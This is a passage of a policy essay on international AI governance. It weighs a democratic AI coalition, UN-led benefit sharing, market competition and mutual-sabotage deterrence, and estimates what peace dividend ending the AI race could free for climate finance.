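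This distinction explains why more money may not win over a rival. The fearful rival in the table would need benefits worth more than 64 units to join, and more than 128 if it thought the coalition had only a 50% chance of keeping its promise. That is more than it would get by winning the race. The original 30 units would be enough if a share of control raised its security from −20 to +20, but sharing control would also give away part of the lead that the coalition's strategy depends on.

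Promises of either kind also need to be believable. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests inspections, penalties agreed in advance and small steps that either side can reverse. For instance, China might halt its most advanced work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if Washington cheated. These methods may not make promises believable near the end of the race, when the side in the lead could break any agreement with few consequences. A coalition that wants to bring China in by agreement should therefore probably try while China can still make it keep its promises.

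### Is the coalition itself a race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the entente would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West scales up AI quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

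If Tegmark is right about control, the rival would gain nothing by winning. Staying out would be worth zero or less to it when either side can finish the race, so even the fearful rival in the table would do better to join. The coalition would not need to offer a large bribe, but both governments would have to believe that the danger was real. Tegmark's own alternative also relies on self-interest. Each country would allow "tool AI" (AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals) once it met national safety standards, and would hold back AGI until developers could show that it was safe. The United States and China would then have reason to align their standards and press other countries to follow.

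Supporters of a coalition reply that China has its own reasons to race and that a secure lead gives democracies room to be careful. Anthropic, comparing two scenarios for 2028, expects that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America defends its advantage in computing power. This autumn's diplomacy gives that argument limited support, since China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel while American chip controls were in force. The controls therefore did not prevent narrow safety talks, but neither side agreed to slow down, which is what Tegmark cares about.

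Amodei no longer wants democracies to scale as quickly as they can, which answers part of the objection. His reason for changing his mind also supports Tegmark's warning about control. They still disagree about China. Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead over China allows, whereas Tegmark thinks pursuing a lead keeps both sides from slowing down. A lead also helps only if whoever holds it uses it to improve safety, but Castillo and Chan reported that Trump responded to the September appeal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

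### Peace through predominance

On this view, peace would come from an imbalance of power. Rivals would not attack because they would expect to lose, and they would later accept an invitation to join because the benefits were better than continued isolation. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies with the upper hand. Such a peace could last as long as the coalition's lead did, but it would be durable only if the coalition could bring its rivals in on terms they would still accept once they were stronger.

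The most dangerous time may be before the lead is secure. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. The coalition's promise of mutual defence is meant to strengthen deterrence, which might prevent this, but the coalition would itself rely on chips from Taiwan.

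Jordan Ryan argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) that rivals should be included from the start. He argues that a closed group cannot easily inspect AI development where the risks are greatest, and that countries that had no part in writing its rules have less reason to accept them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients, although many are highly exposed to AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Ryan notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system were designed for rivals as well as friends. He also acknowledges that inspection can be hard to agree on, since the United States walked away from talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons in 2001.

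O'Keefe accepts that China may eventually have to be admitted, because a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken a coalition that excluded China. But by then China would need the coalition's chips less and could demand more for joining. Waiting makes sense only if the controls keep China behind long enough that the coalition's offer is still valuable to China when it is made.

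## The case for sharing first, through the UN and development institutions

Supporters of sharing first want poorer countries to have AI's benefits whether or not the great powers ever strike a bargain. They would work through the UN, development banks and any group of governments willing to start. Members of a coalition would instead offer those benefits as a reward for joining. Of the five claims behind the larger promise, the case for sharing first depends only on the half of the last one that concerns sharing.

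One practical reason not to wait is that countries need years to build the foundations for benefiting from AI. Its benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist", Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations release. The gap is already wide. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, as Boechat (2026) reported in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*.

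### Many institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the fullest argument for dividing the work among institutions. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with a framework treaty, a scientific panel, a Green Climate Fund, loans from development banks and a network of cities.

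The Carnegie Endowment divides the work on AI into four functions and asks how well existing institutions would serve as models for each:

1. Building scientific understanding. The UN's climate panel is the usual model, but its assessments take six or seven years, and a report on AI that took so long would be out of date.
2. Setting standards. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how countries apply its safety rules. AI has too many uses for one agency to do the same.
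3. Sharing access and benefits. The possible models are the global health funds and the civilian side of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
4. Promoting collective security. The tools range from inspections and export controls to hotlines and plans for a crisis.

Separate institutions can move at their own pace and choose their own members. Every country can join a scientific panel while a few chipmaking countries coordinate their export controls, and neither group has to wait for a treaty. This separation is the main attraction for anyone who cares most about sharing, because under a single regime a dispute about inspecting American data centres could hold up money for rural clinics in Malawi.

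The drawback is that nobody is in charge, so institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. A government that dislikes one body's rules can also turn to another, which diplomats call forum shopping. Duplication already looks likely for AI. In July a new AI for Good Global Commission brought together heads of state and technology executives to help people who are still offline. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, has proposed a global hub for AI training and technology transfer, and the leaders who signed September's call want the UN to consider another institution. Climate negotiators have added COP31's voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*.

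The two models for sharing differ mainly in the conditions they attach. The health funds let governments design their own programmes, while the nuclear treaty gives countries access to civilian technology only if they accept inspections and give up nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI sharing to end up somewhere between the two. The nuclear conditions held because both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of weapons, so a country that wanted a reactor had no other supplier to turn to. If the United States and China cannot agree on common conditions for AI, countries may respond to strict Western conditions by buying from China instead.

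### What the UN's panel and dialogue can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every UN region. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments what the evidence shows but cannot set rules or hand out money. The co-chairs declined even to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

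The panel's November brief on capacity-building supports the case for starting now. Countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, as Xinhua summarised it in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Developers can build a useful language model at low cost if they start from an open model, rent computing power and add carefully chosen local data. Data and the rules for managing it can serve many projects, yet they attract the least investment. In health and agriculture, systems built for one task have already brought documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

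The same brief shows why providing access is not enough. AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass its safety protections more easily in some of them. A health ministry that imports a chatbot tested in English therefore needs native speakers of local languages to retest it, and many ministries have nobody who can organise that.

This comes close to advice, and some newspapers reported it that way. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains the risk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A scientific panel needs governments to accept it and scientists to trust it, and loses authority if it fails to balance the two.

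The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most of the other groups put safety first. A regime will probably have to offer more than safety to attract most governments.

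The Dialogue gives those governments a voice but no resources. It does not negotiate, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) still want the UN to lead, because 118 countries have no part in existing international AI initiatives. They propose a "roadmap" with six annexes, including one covering shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary trust fund. Governments would have to negotiate those annexes, so they would first need to give the Dialogue a stronger mandate or use another forum.

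### Money announced and money paid

The UN Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The proposal sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 for those with almost no AI capacity to 4 for those that develop leading models. The fund would give countries in the lowest tier a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

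An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Divided equally among all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, that would be $11 million to $33 million each. This could pay for a national AI centre and some training, but it would not create another competitor at the frontier. The fund would therefore avoid the danger that a new competitor adds in the racing model.

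All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower. The proposal cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the fund would need more than seven years to collect $1 billion.

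The Secretary-General listed no pledges to the fund in that July 2025 proposal, though donors may have made some since. He warned that sponsors had announced several other AI funds without saying clearly where the money would come from. Even if a planned $60 billion fund for Africa reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

Africa has a second large plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched in Nairobi in February 2026. They aim to direct $1 billion a year towards AI for a decade, starting in five countries and reaching 20 by the end of 2027. According to UNDP (2026), governments, development lenders and private investors already have the capital, and it "needs a shared focus". The "10 billion" is more a target for other people's investment than a budget. In each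 country, staff would look for ways to raise productivity, prepare projects for financing and then bring investors together. Planned uses include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and tools to help clinics make decisions.

The sponsors say the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. That is $400 of investment per job, so most of the jobs would also have to depend on other spending. Their October announcement gave no figure for money committed or paid.

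| Programme | Sum announced or proposed | Commitments and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion to start | No pledges in the July 2025 proposal |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Plans still preliminary in July 2025 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | No figure in the October 2026 announcement |
| AI for Development | $100 million | Committed by early 2024; amount paid unclear |

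AI for Development, the smallest programme in the table, has the firmest backing. Britain leads it with the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation, and the partners committed the $100 million to AI skills and computing power in Africa, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building its own institution. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. China says the organisation's aims are international cooperation and global governance in AI, and has presented it as a way to help countries build their own capability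 rather than as an exclusive club.

No Western country signed. Ten of the signatories were African, more than a third of the total, yet speakers at a policy forum the following week saw few African members, according to Tanner and colleagues. The speakers' other criticism, that the event was more about appearances than clear commitments, is harder to dismiss. They noted that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises.

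Washington leads a rival initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. The State Department then invited bids for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each. The money already exists in an American chip programme, but the first project is a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports, which has little to do with sharing AI's gains.

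### How a gift can become leverage

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that such offers could leave poorer countries more dependent. They compare AI sharing to foreign aid, which powerful states also use to win influence. A government that falls out with one aid donor can often turn to a middle power, but middle powers have much less AI to offer, so choosing an AI supplier comes close to choosing an ally. Sharing designed to serve American strategy may get results sooner, because Washington has a reason to pay for it, but the recipients may gain little ability to build AI themselves or to bargain over it.

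Wiaterek and Snoeij note, among other earlier disappointments, that countries that supplied genetic samples for research have usually not received a fair share of the resulting medicines. They acknowledge that fairness alone "barely influences decision-making" and suggest looking for countries with enough market power to demand better terms. India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, might insist on the means to develop frontier systems locally as well as access to finished ones.

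A supplier can coerce a country that depends on it, and the threat is stronger the longer the country would need to find a replacement. Suppose a country runs its clinics and tax office on a foreign model, and the services are worth $200 million a year. If replacing the model would take two years, losing access would cost $400 million, and the government might give in to any demand that cost less. If a second supplier could take over in three months, the loss would be $50 million. These losses are the same whether the country bought the service or received it as a gift.

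In June, the United States briefly restricted two Anthropic models, showing that a supplier's government can cut off access quickly. The US government does not seem to have been seeking concessions from the countries affected, but the restriction prompted calls in India to develop domestic AI faster, and many Pax Silica signatories have sought reassurance that they will keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, though a supplier could also break a promise of such access.

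Overlapping institutions offer a small country some protection because it can go elsewhere when a supplier makes threats, although this forum shopping also makes rules harder to enforce. A recipient that nobody can cut off is safe from blackmail, but the supplier also cannot stop it from misusing what it has received, which is a problem for anyone who wants to attach safety conditions. Supporters of a coalition would accept more dependence to keep that control. Supporters of sharing first would give some of it up to make recipients less dependent, which is easier to defend for a crop-advice system than for a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

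Sending the help through the UN does not remove the problem. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that the UN's reliance on private investment and cross-border data flows could make poorer countries more reliant on the Global North's digital infrastructure. The fund proposal gives this objection some support, because it suggests that companies could provide computing credits or training cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A country that builds its first public services on those credits may find it expensive to leave the provider when the credits run out.

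### Sharing without the leading states

Sceptics reply that the UN and the development banks own very little of what they propose to share. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have the remaining 10%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Camelli and de Mooij add that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A UN fund could buy time on those machines, but only while the companies and their governments were willing to sell it.

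Open models are the best answer to this. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a university in Nairobi can adapt one without permission from Washington or Beijing. But somebody still has to pay to develop the next model, and speakers at the July forum noticed that Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure, for example by releasing models in stages. If that continues, countries that rely on open models could keep the ones they have but fall further behind.

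How much sharing first can achieve depends on where AI's gains come from. Existing models and a few billion dollars could achieve a great deal without a great-power agreement if most of the gains come from better farming advice, diagnosis and teaching. But if most of the gains are profits for the owners of frontier systems, training and cheap computing credits will not give poorer countries a share. They would need the consent of the companies that earn those profits and of the governments that can tax them.

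## The case for keeping competition

Defenders of competition think an international regime could destroy many of the benefits its supporters hope to share. They argue that markets already spread AI, that a single controller could become a tyrant or a slow monopoly, that threats of sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty, and that regulation would let a rival take the lead. These arguments are independent, so someone who expects markets to fail poor countries can still fear a monopoly on AI.

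### Markets already spread AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that programmes for sharing AI's benefits would be redundant if companies spread those benefits widely and quickly anyway. Growing populations and rising incomes make many poorer countries attractive markets, and software crosses borders more easily than machinery.

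AI has spread quickly. High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The lag was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

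Prices have fallen too. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Competing companies also give some of their models away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which advocates open software, puts the gap at about four months in September and reports that leading open models cost 30% to 60% as much as the closed models it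 compares them with. A farm adviser or a clinic can easily wait four months for a cheaper model.

But AI can reach a country quickly without many people there using it. The table combines the World Bank report's ChatGPT figures with those on the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page.

| Country income level | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits per internet user in high-income countries, as a multiple of this group's, May 2025 |
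|---|---|---|
| High | Nearly 25% | 1 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 3 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 8 |
| Low | 0.7% | Nearly 50 |

These figures cover only people who are online, so they understate the gap between whole populations. About 2 billion people still have no internet access, as Bika (2026) reported in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*.

Each side can cite more recent figures. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South (about 5.2%, against 4.7% in the North). The difference in growth rates is small enough to be a rounding error, so it is safest to conclude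 that use is growing at about the same rate in both, from a much lower base in the South.

Much of the unevenness comes from things AI companies do not sell. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also links low AI use to language. Fewer people use AI in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Products built for richer customers can also work badly elsewhere. The World Bank describes a medical tool, trained on data from high-income countries, that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria.

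This evidence shows that markets are not enough, not that ending competition would help. A treaty on frontier AI would not connect a school to the grid, and a single developer would have even less reason to serve Malawi than several competing ones. The figures support the kind of public spending that advocates of putting sharing first propose, and governments can pay for it while companies compete.

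The argument is less secure where it relies on free models. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban this summer before deciding against it.

### The danger of a single controller

Forethought's doubts about a joint project are especially useful because it supports one. Its note on the design lists worse decision-making, bureaucracy and concentrated power as reasons why well-regulated private companies might do better. It also says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly largely under US control. Forethought presents this as a reason for the United States to join, but it is also a reason for other countries to stay out.

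A monopoly can be slow because its customers have no other supplier. In Forethought's design, any four of the nine founders could hold up a medical system that the other five wanted. A monopoly would also face less pressure to cut prices. Competition between manufacturers, for example, helped make solar panels cheap.

Competition's effect on safety is harder to judge. If several developers try different methods of controlling AI, one developer's accident can warn the others, while a single project might use the same mistaken method everywhere. But the warning helps only if the world survives the accident. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

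The fear of tyranny is more serious because a body strong enough to stop everyone else from building frontier AI might be too strong for anyone to stop. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is safer than a single country because each member would demand checks for fear of the others, and because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. If each of nine leaders had a 10% chance of wanting to, a project run by one of them would carry a 10% risk of a takeover. If a takeover needed the support of six, and their ambitions were independent, the risk would be about 1 in 16,000.

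That calculation makes the coalition look safer than it is, because it assumes the members' ambitions are independent, and authoritarian movements often spread between countries. A president who sent soldiers into a data centre also wouldn't need six votes. Because half of the computing power would be on American soil, the shutdown switches and the divided model matter more than the voting rules.

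As further safeguards, Forethought proposes that the members forbid the developer to make the AI loyal to any single country or person, and that they replace the treaty with a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But five years may be too long. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the economy could double every year after AGI. At that rate, output would grow 32-fold in five years, and whoever controlled the project by then might have little reason to negotiate.

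Competition does not guarantee that power stays divided either. If one company or government won the race, it could end up with the same power and no partners to restrain it. The objection is therefore strongest if several developers are likely to stay close to one another. Raschka's figures suggest they are close today, but a developer whose AI could rapidly improve itself might pull away. The objection also applies less to designs that pool nothing. O'Keefe's coalition would leave frontier AI to private companies, and Miotti's treaty would, at first, leave nobody with the most powerful systems. Even so, an agency that enforced a worldwide ban would have great power over who could use advanced chips.

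### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Some strategists think rivals can keep one another in check without giving up their own AI programmes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

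The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. Its rivals would rather wreck the project than let that happen, and they could probably do so, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that use a lot of power. They might begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not try to dominate the others. States could continue ordinary competition short of such an attempt, and none would have to trust a rival's promises.

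Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 units to a state, continued competition is worth 50, and a bid that rivals sabotage is worth 20. If nothing but sabotage can stop a bid, it is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 37.5%. To deter such bids, rivals must therefore be able to stop more than 62.5% of them. If they have an 80% chance of noticing a bid in time and an 80% chance of then stopping it, they will stop 64%, which is just enough. If the chance of noticing falls to 60%, they will stop only 48%, and a bid becomes worthwhile.

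Critics have focused on whether states would notice a rival's bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would find it much harder to watch one another's progress than the strategy assumes. Better algorithms make monitoring even harder. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a project that fills nine data centres today will need only one in two years' time. A false alarm would be just as dangerous, because a government that mistook a commercial training run for a bid for dominance might attack without cause.

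The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name MAIM suggests. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted it in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), partly because nothing in AI progress is as clear a trigger as a missile launch. Mutual assured destruction relies on each side's threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence estimate. If its target has nuclear weapons, the attacker must also expect retaliation, so the threat is believable only if losing the AI race looks worse than risking a war.

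A defender can reply that states that feared a rival's AI would consider sabotaging it whether or not anyone had planned for this, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their escalation steps clear and to keep data centres away from cities. In its most developed form, MAIM would include inspections and perhaps switches with which several states could halt a dangerous project. Deterrence would then look a lot like a regime, because states would have agreed on limits and ways of enforcing them, though they would still own separate projects.

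### Washington's case against regulation

The Trump administration argues that regulation slows innovation and growth, and that a country that accepts it will lose the lead to one that does not. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He suspected that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

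Officials have applied the same reasoning abroad. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He rejected global governance of AI again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Trump took the same position in his UN speech in September and his remarks in Shenzhen.

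The administration wants AI to spread through sales. Its action plan calls for exporting American chips, models and software to allies as complete packages. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump officials see access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. But buyers would depend on a single supplier and could lose access, as the brief restriction on Anthropic's models in June showed.

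The argument about the lead has some force because the gap between American and Chinese models is small. If American rules delayed every release by two months and Moonshot AI did not have to follow them, a 93-day gap would shrink to about one month. But if the rules delayed both countries equally, the gap would stay at 93 days. The argument is therefore strong against rules that bind only American companies and much weaker against a regime that binds China too. To use it against such a regime, officials would have to show that China could cheat without being caught, or that it would never join.

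The claim about growth is harder to assess. The World Bank says that definitive evidence that AI speeds up economic growth is still hard to find, so nobody can say how much output would be lost if AI were delayed by a few months. Firms that have not adopted AI mainly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs, and rules on the most advanced models would not affect the lack of knowledge. A delay could still do serious harm if those models sped up medical research, because patients could die before a cure arrived.

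### Who would accept narrow rules

The Trump administration comes closest to rejecting any regime, because it objects to international control itself, whatever the voting system. Even so, it has agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China, and its action plan includes federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. It accepts safety work that it can direct or withdraw from, but not an outside body with authority over American companies.

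Other defenders of competition would accept binding rules if companies and states could keep building AI separately. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced chips and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. People who mainly fear a monopoly could also support compulsory testing and incident reports, if the cost did not drive small developers out. They would refuse a joint project, and many would refuse a long halt because it would delay progress.

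A regime limited to testing, incident reports and chip tracking could therefore attract support well beyond those who want to end the race. It would be easier to agree on because competitors could keep racing. But they would still spend most of their current AI budgets on AI, so the regime would deliver less of the peace, climate cooperation and shared benefits that a broader one promises.

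## Would ending the race free resources for other problems?

Ending the AI race could free some public money, but probably too little to close the gap in climate finance. Countries fund their militaries for many reasons besides AI, and after the Cold War governments mostly used what they saved on military spending to borrow less. Much of the money in AI is private, so governments could redirect it only by taxing it or by making other investments more attractive.

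### The sums involved

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. Spending equaled 2.5% of world output and rose for the eleventh year in a row. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion. American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine, while European spending rose by 14%.

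Technology companies now invest about a quarter as much as the world spends on its armed forces. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Some of this money would go into ordinary cloud computing anyway. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put AI's share at about 75% for these four companies and Oracle. At that share, the four would spend about $550 billion on AI in 2026.

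Climate finance is much smaller. Thwaites (2026) reports in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* that developed countries provided or mobilised a record $136.7 billion for developing countries in 2024. NRDC's *International Climate Finance Goals Tracker* explains the four goals governments have set for increasing climate finance. The broadest is at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035 in international climate finance for developing countries, from all public and private sources. Within that total, developed countries agreed to lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

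Public money is moving away from both targets. Most donors' pledges expired in 2025, and Gabbatiss's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026) found that only five countries had announced new multi-year ones. The total pledged has dropped from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. The COP31 climate summit in November did little to reverse this. Countries could not agree on a closing pact or decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

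### A simple calculation

The yearly amount that a regime would send to shared problems can be written as

R × s × a − C

where R is the spending that rivalry causes, s is the share of it that the regime ends, a is the share of the savings that governments redirect to shared problems, and C is the cost of the regime.

Suppose R is $3 trillion, s is 10% and a is 20%. Before its own costs, the regime would save $300 billion a year and send $60 billion of that to shared problems. The $60 billion is less than 5% of the $1.3 trillion target, but it is 20% of the $300 billion target and about twice the recent fall in public climate pledges.

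A 10% increase in any of the three factors raises the result by 10%. In this example, one more percentage point of s adds $6 billion, while one more percentage point of a adds $3 billion. If either is zero, no money reaches shared problems, however large R is. Both are much harder to estimate than R, because nobody has measured how far an AI agreement would cut military budgets, and a depends on decisions that governments have not yet made.

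Using SIPRI's world total for R barely changes the answer, which becomes $58 billion. But that total includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI or to rivalry between the great powers. For example, Nigeria raised its military budget by 55% in 2025 as it fought insurgents, and Algeria and Morocco arm largely against each other. The combined budgets of the United States and China, $1,290 billion, are a better value for R. With the same s and a, they would yield about $26 billion, or 2% of the $1.3 trillion target. Adding Japan and Taiwan, which both worry about China, would raise the result only to $27 billion.

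### What happened after the Cold War

The best evidence comes from the end of the Cold War. Clements, Gupta and Schiff (1997) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that military spending fell by a third, from 3.6% of world output in 1990 to 2.4% in 1995. If governments had kept to the 1990 rate, they would have spent about $345 billion more in 1995. Military spending averaged 1.9% of output between 2010 and 2018, about half its Cold War level, according to the Center for Global Development (2019).

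Better relations between the superpowers explain only part of the fall. Davoodi, Clements and colleagues (2001), in *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment*, attributed 66% of it to easing international tensions, most of the rest to easing regional tensions, and a smaller part to IMF programmes that required governments to repair their finances. Two thirds of a one-third drop is about 22%, which suggests that an s of 10% assumes an AI agreement would reduce military spending almost half as much as the end of the Cold War did. This comparison is rough because the two studies may not cover exactly the same countries and years.

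Expecting an end to the AI race to free military spending, as the end of the Cold War did, seems optimistic. The Soviet Union didn't just stop competing; it collapsed. Former communist countries made some of the deepest cuts in military spending, averaging 5% of their output, while industrial countries cut less than 1%. An AI regime would leave both the American and Chinese governments in place, along with their dispute over Taiwan. Governments also have other reasons to maintain armies. The number of active conflicts has reached levels not seen since the end of the Second World War, according to IMF research in Global Issues' *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026).

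Clements and Gupta studied 80 developing and formerly communist countries between 1985 and 1992. The 51 that reduced military spending cut it by an average of 2% of output, but they also cut their other spending by 1.6%. The savings went mainly into smaller deficits and, in some cases, lower taxes.

The military cuts may still have helped other programmes, because governments short of money might otherwise have cut those programmes more deeply. Among the ten developing countries with the largest military cuts, the seven with data raised social spending by an average of 2.1% of output. Three of the five industrial countries with the largest cuts spent more on health, education and housing. But most of this spending went to schools and hospitals at home. The study contains no evidence that governments spent a fifth of their savings on problems they shared with other countries.

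A peace dividend might also make countries richer, which the formula leaves out. Knight, Villanueva and Loayza (1995), in *The Peace Dividend*, argued that military spending slows growth by reducing investment and diverting resources from better uses. Their simulations suggested that the military cuts of the late 1980s could substantially raise long-run output, and that a secure global peace would allow further gains.

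A review by Gupta, one of the IMF economists, shows that later research is divided. The review, *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*, describes a study of 83 countries that linked each extra percentage point of military spending to an 8.5% fall in output per person over 20 years. If that were a reliable rule, cutting world military spending by a tenth, or 0.25% of output, would raise output per person by about 2% after 20 years. On today's world output of roughly $115 trillion, that would be more than $2 trillion a year, far more than the $60 billion in the example.

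However, Gupta also cites an analysis of many studies that found military spending had a negligible effect on growth in poorer countries and a positive one in advanced economies, which do most of the world's military spending. Military research helped produce GPS and the internet, for instance. The growth effect could therefore be the largest part of a peace dividend, or it might not exist. Governments would still have to decide to spend any extra tax revenue on shared problems.

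### The Nobel laureates' 2% proposal

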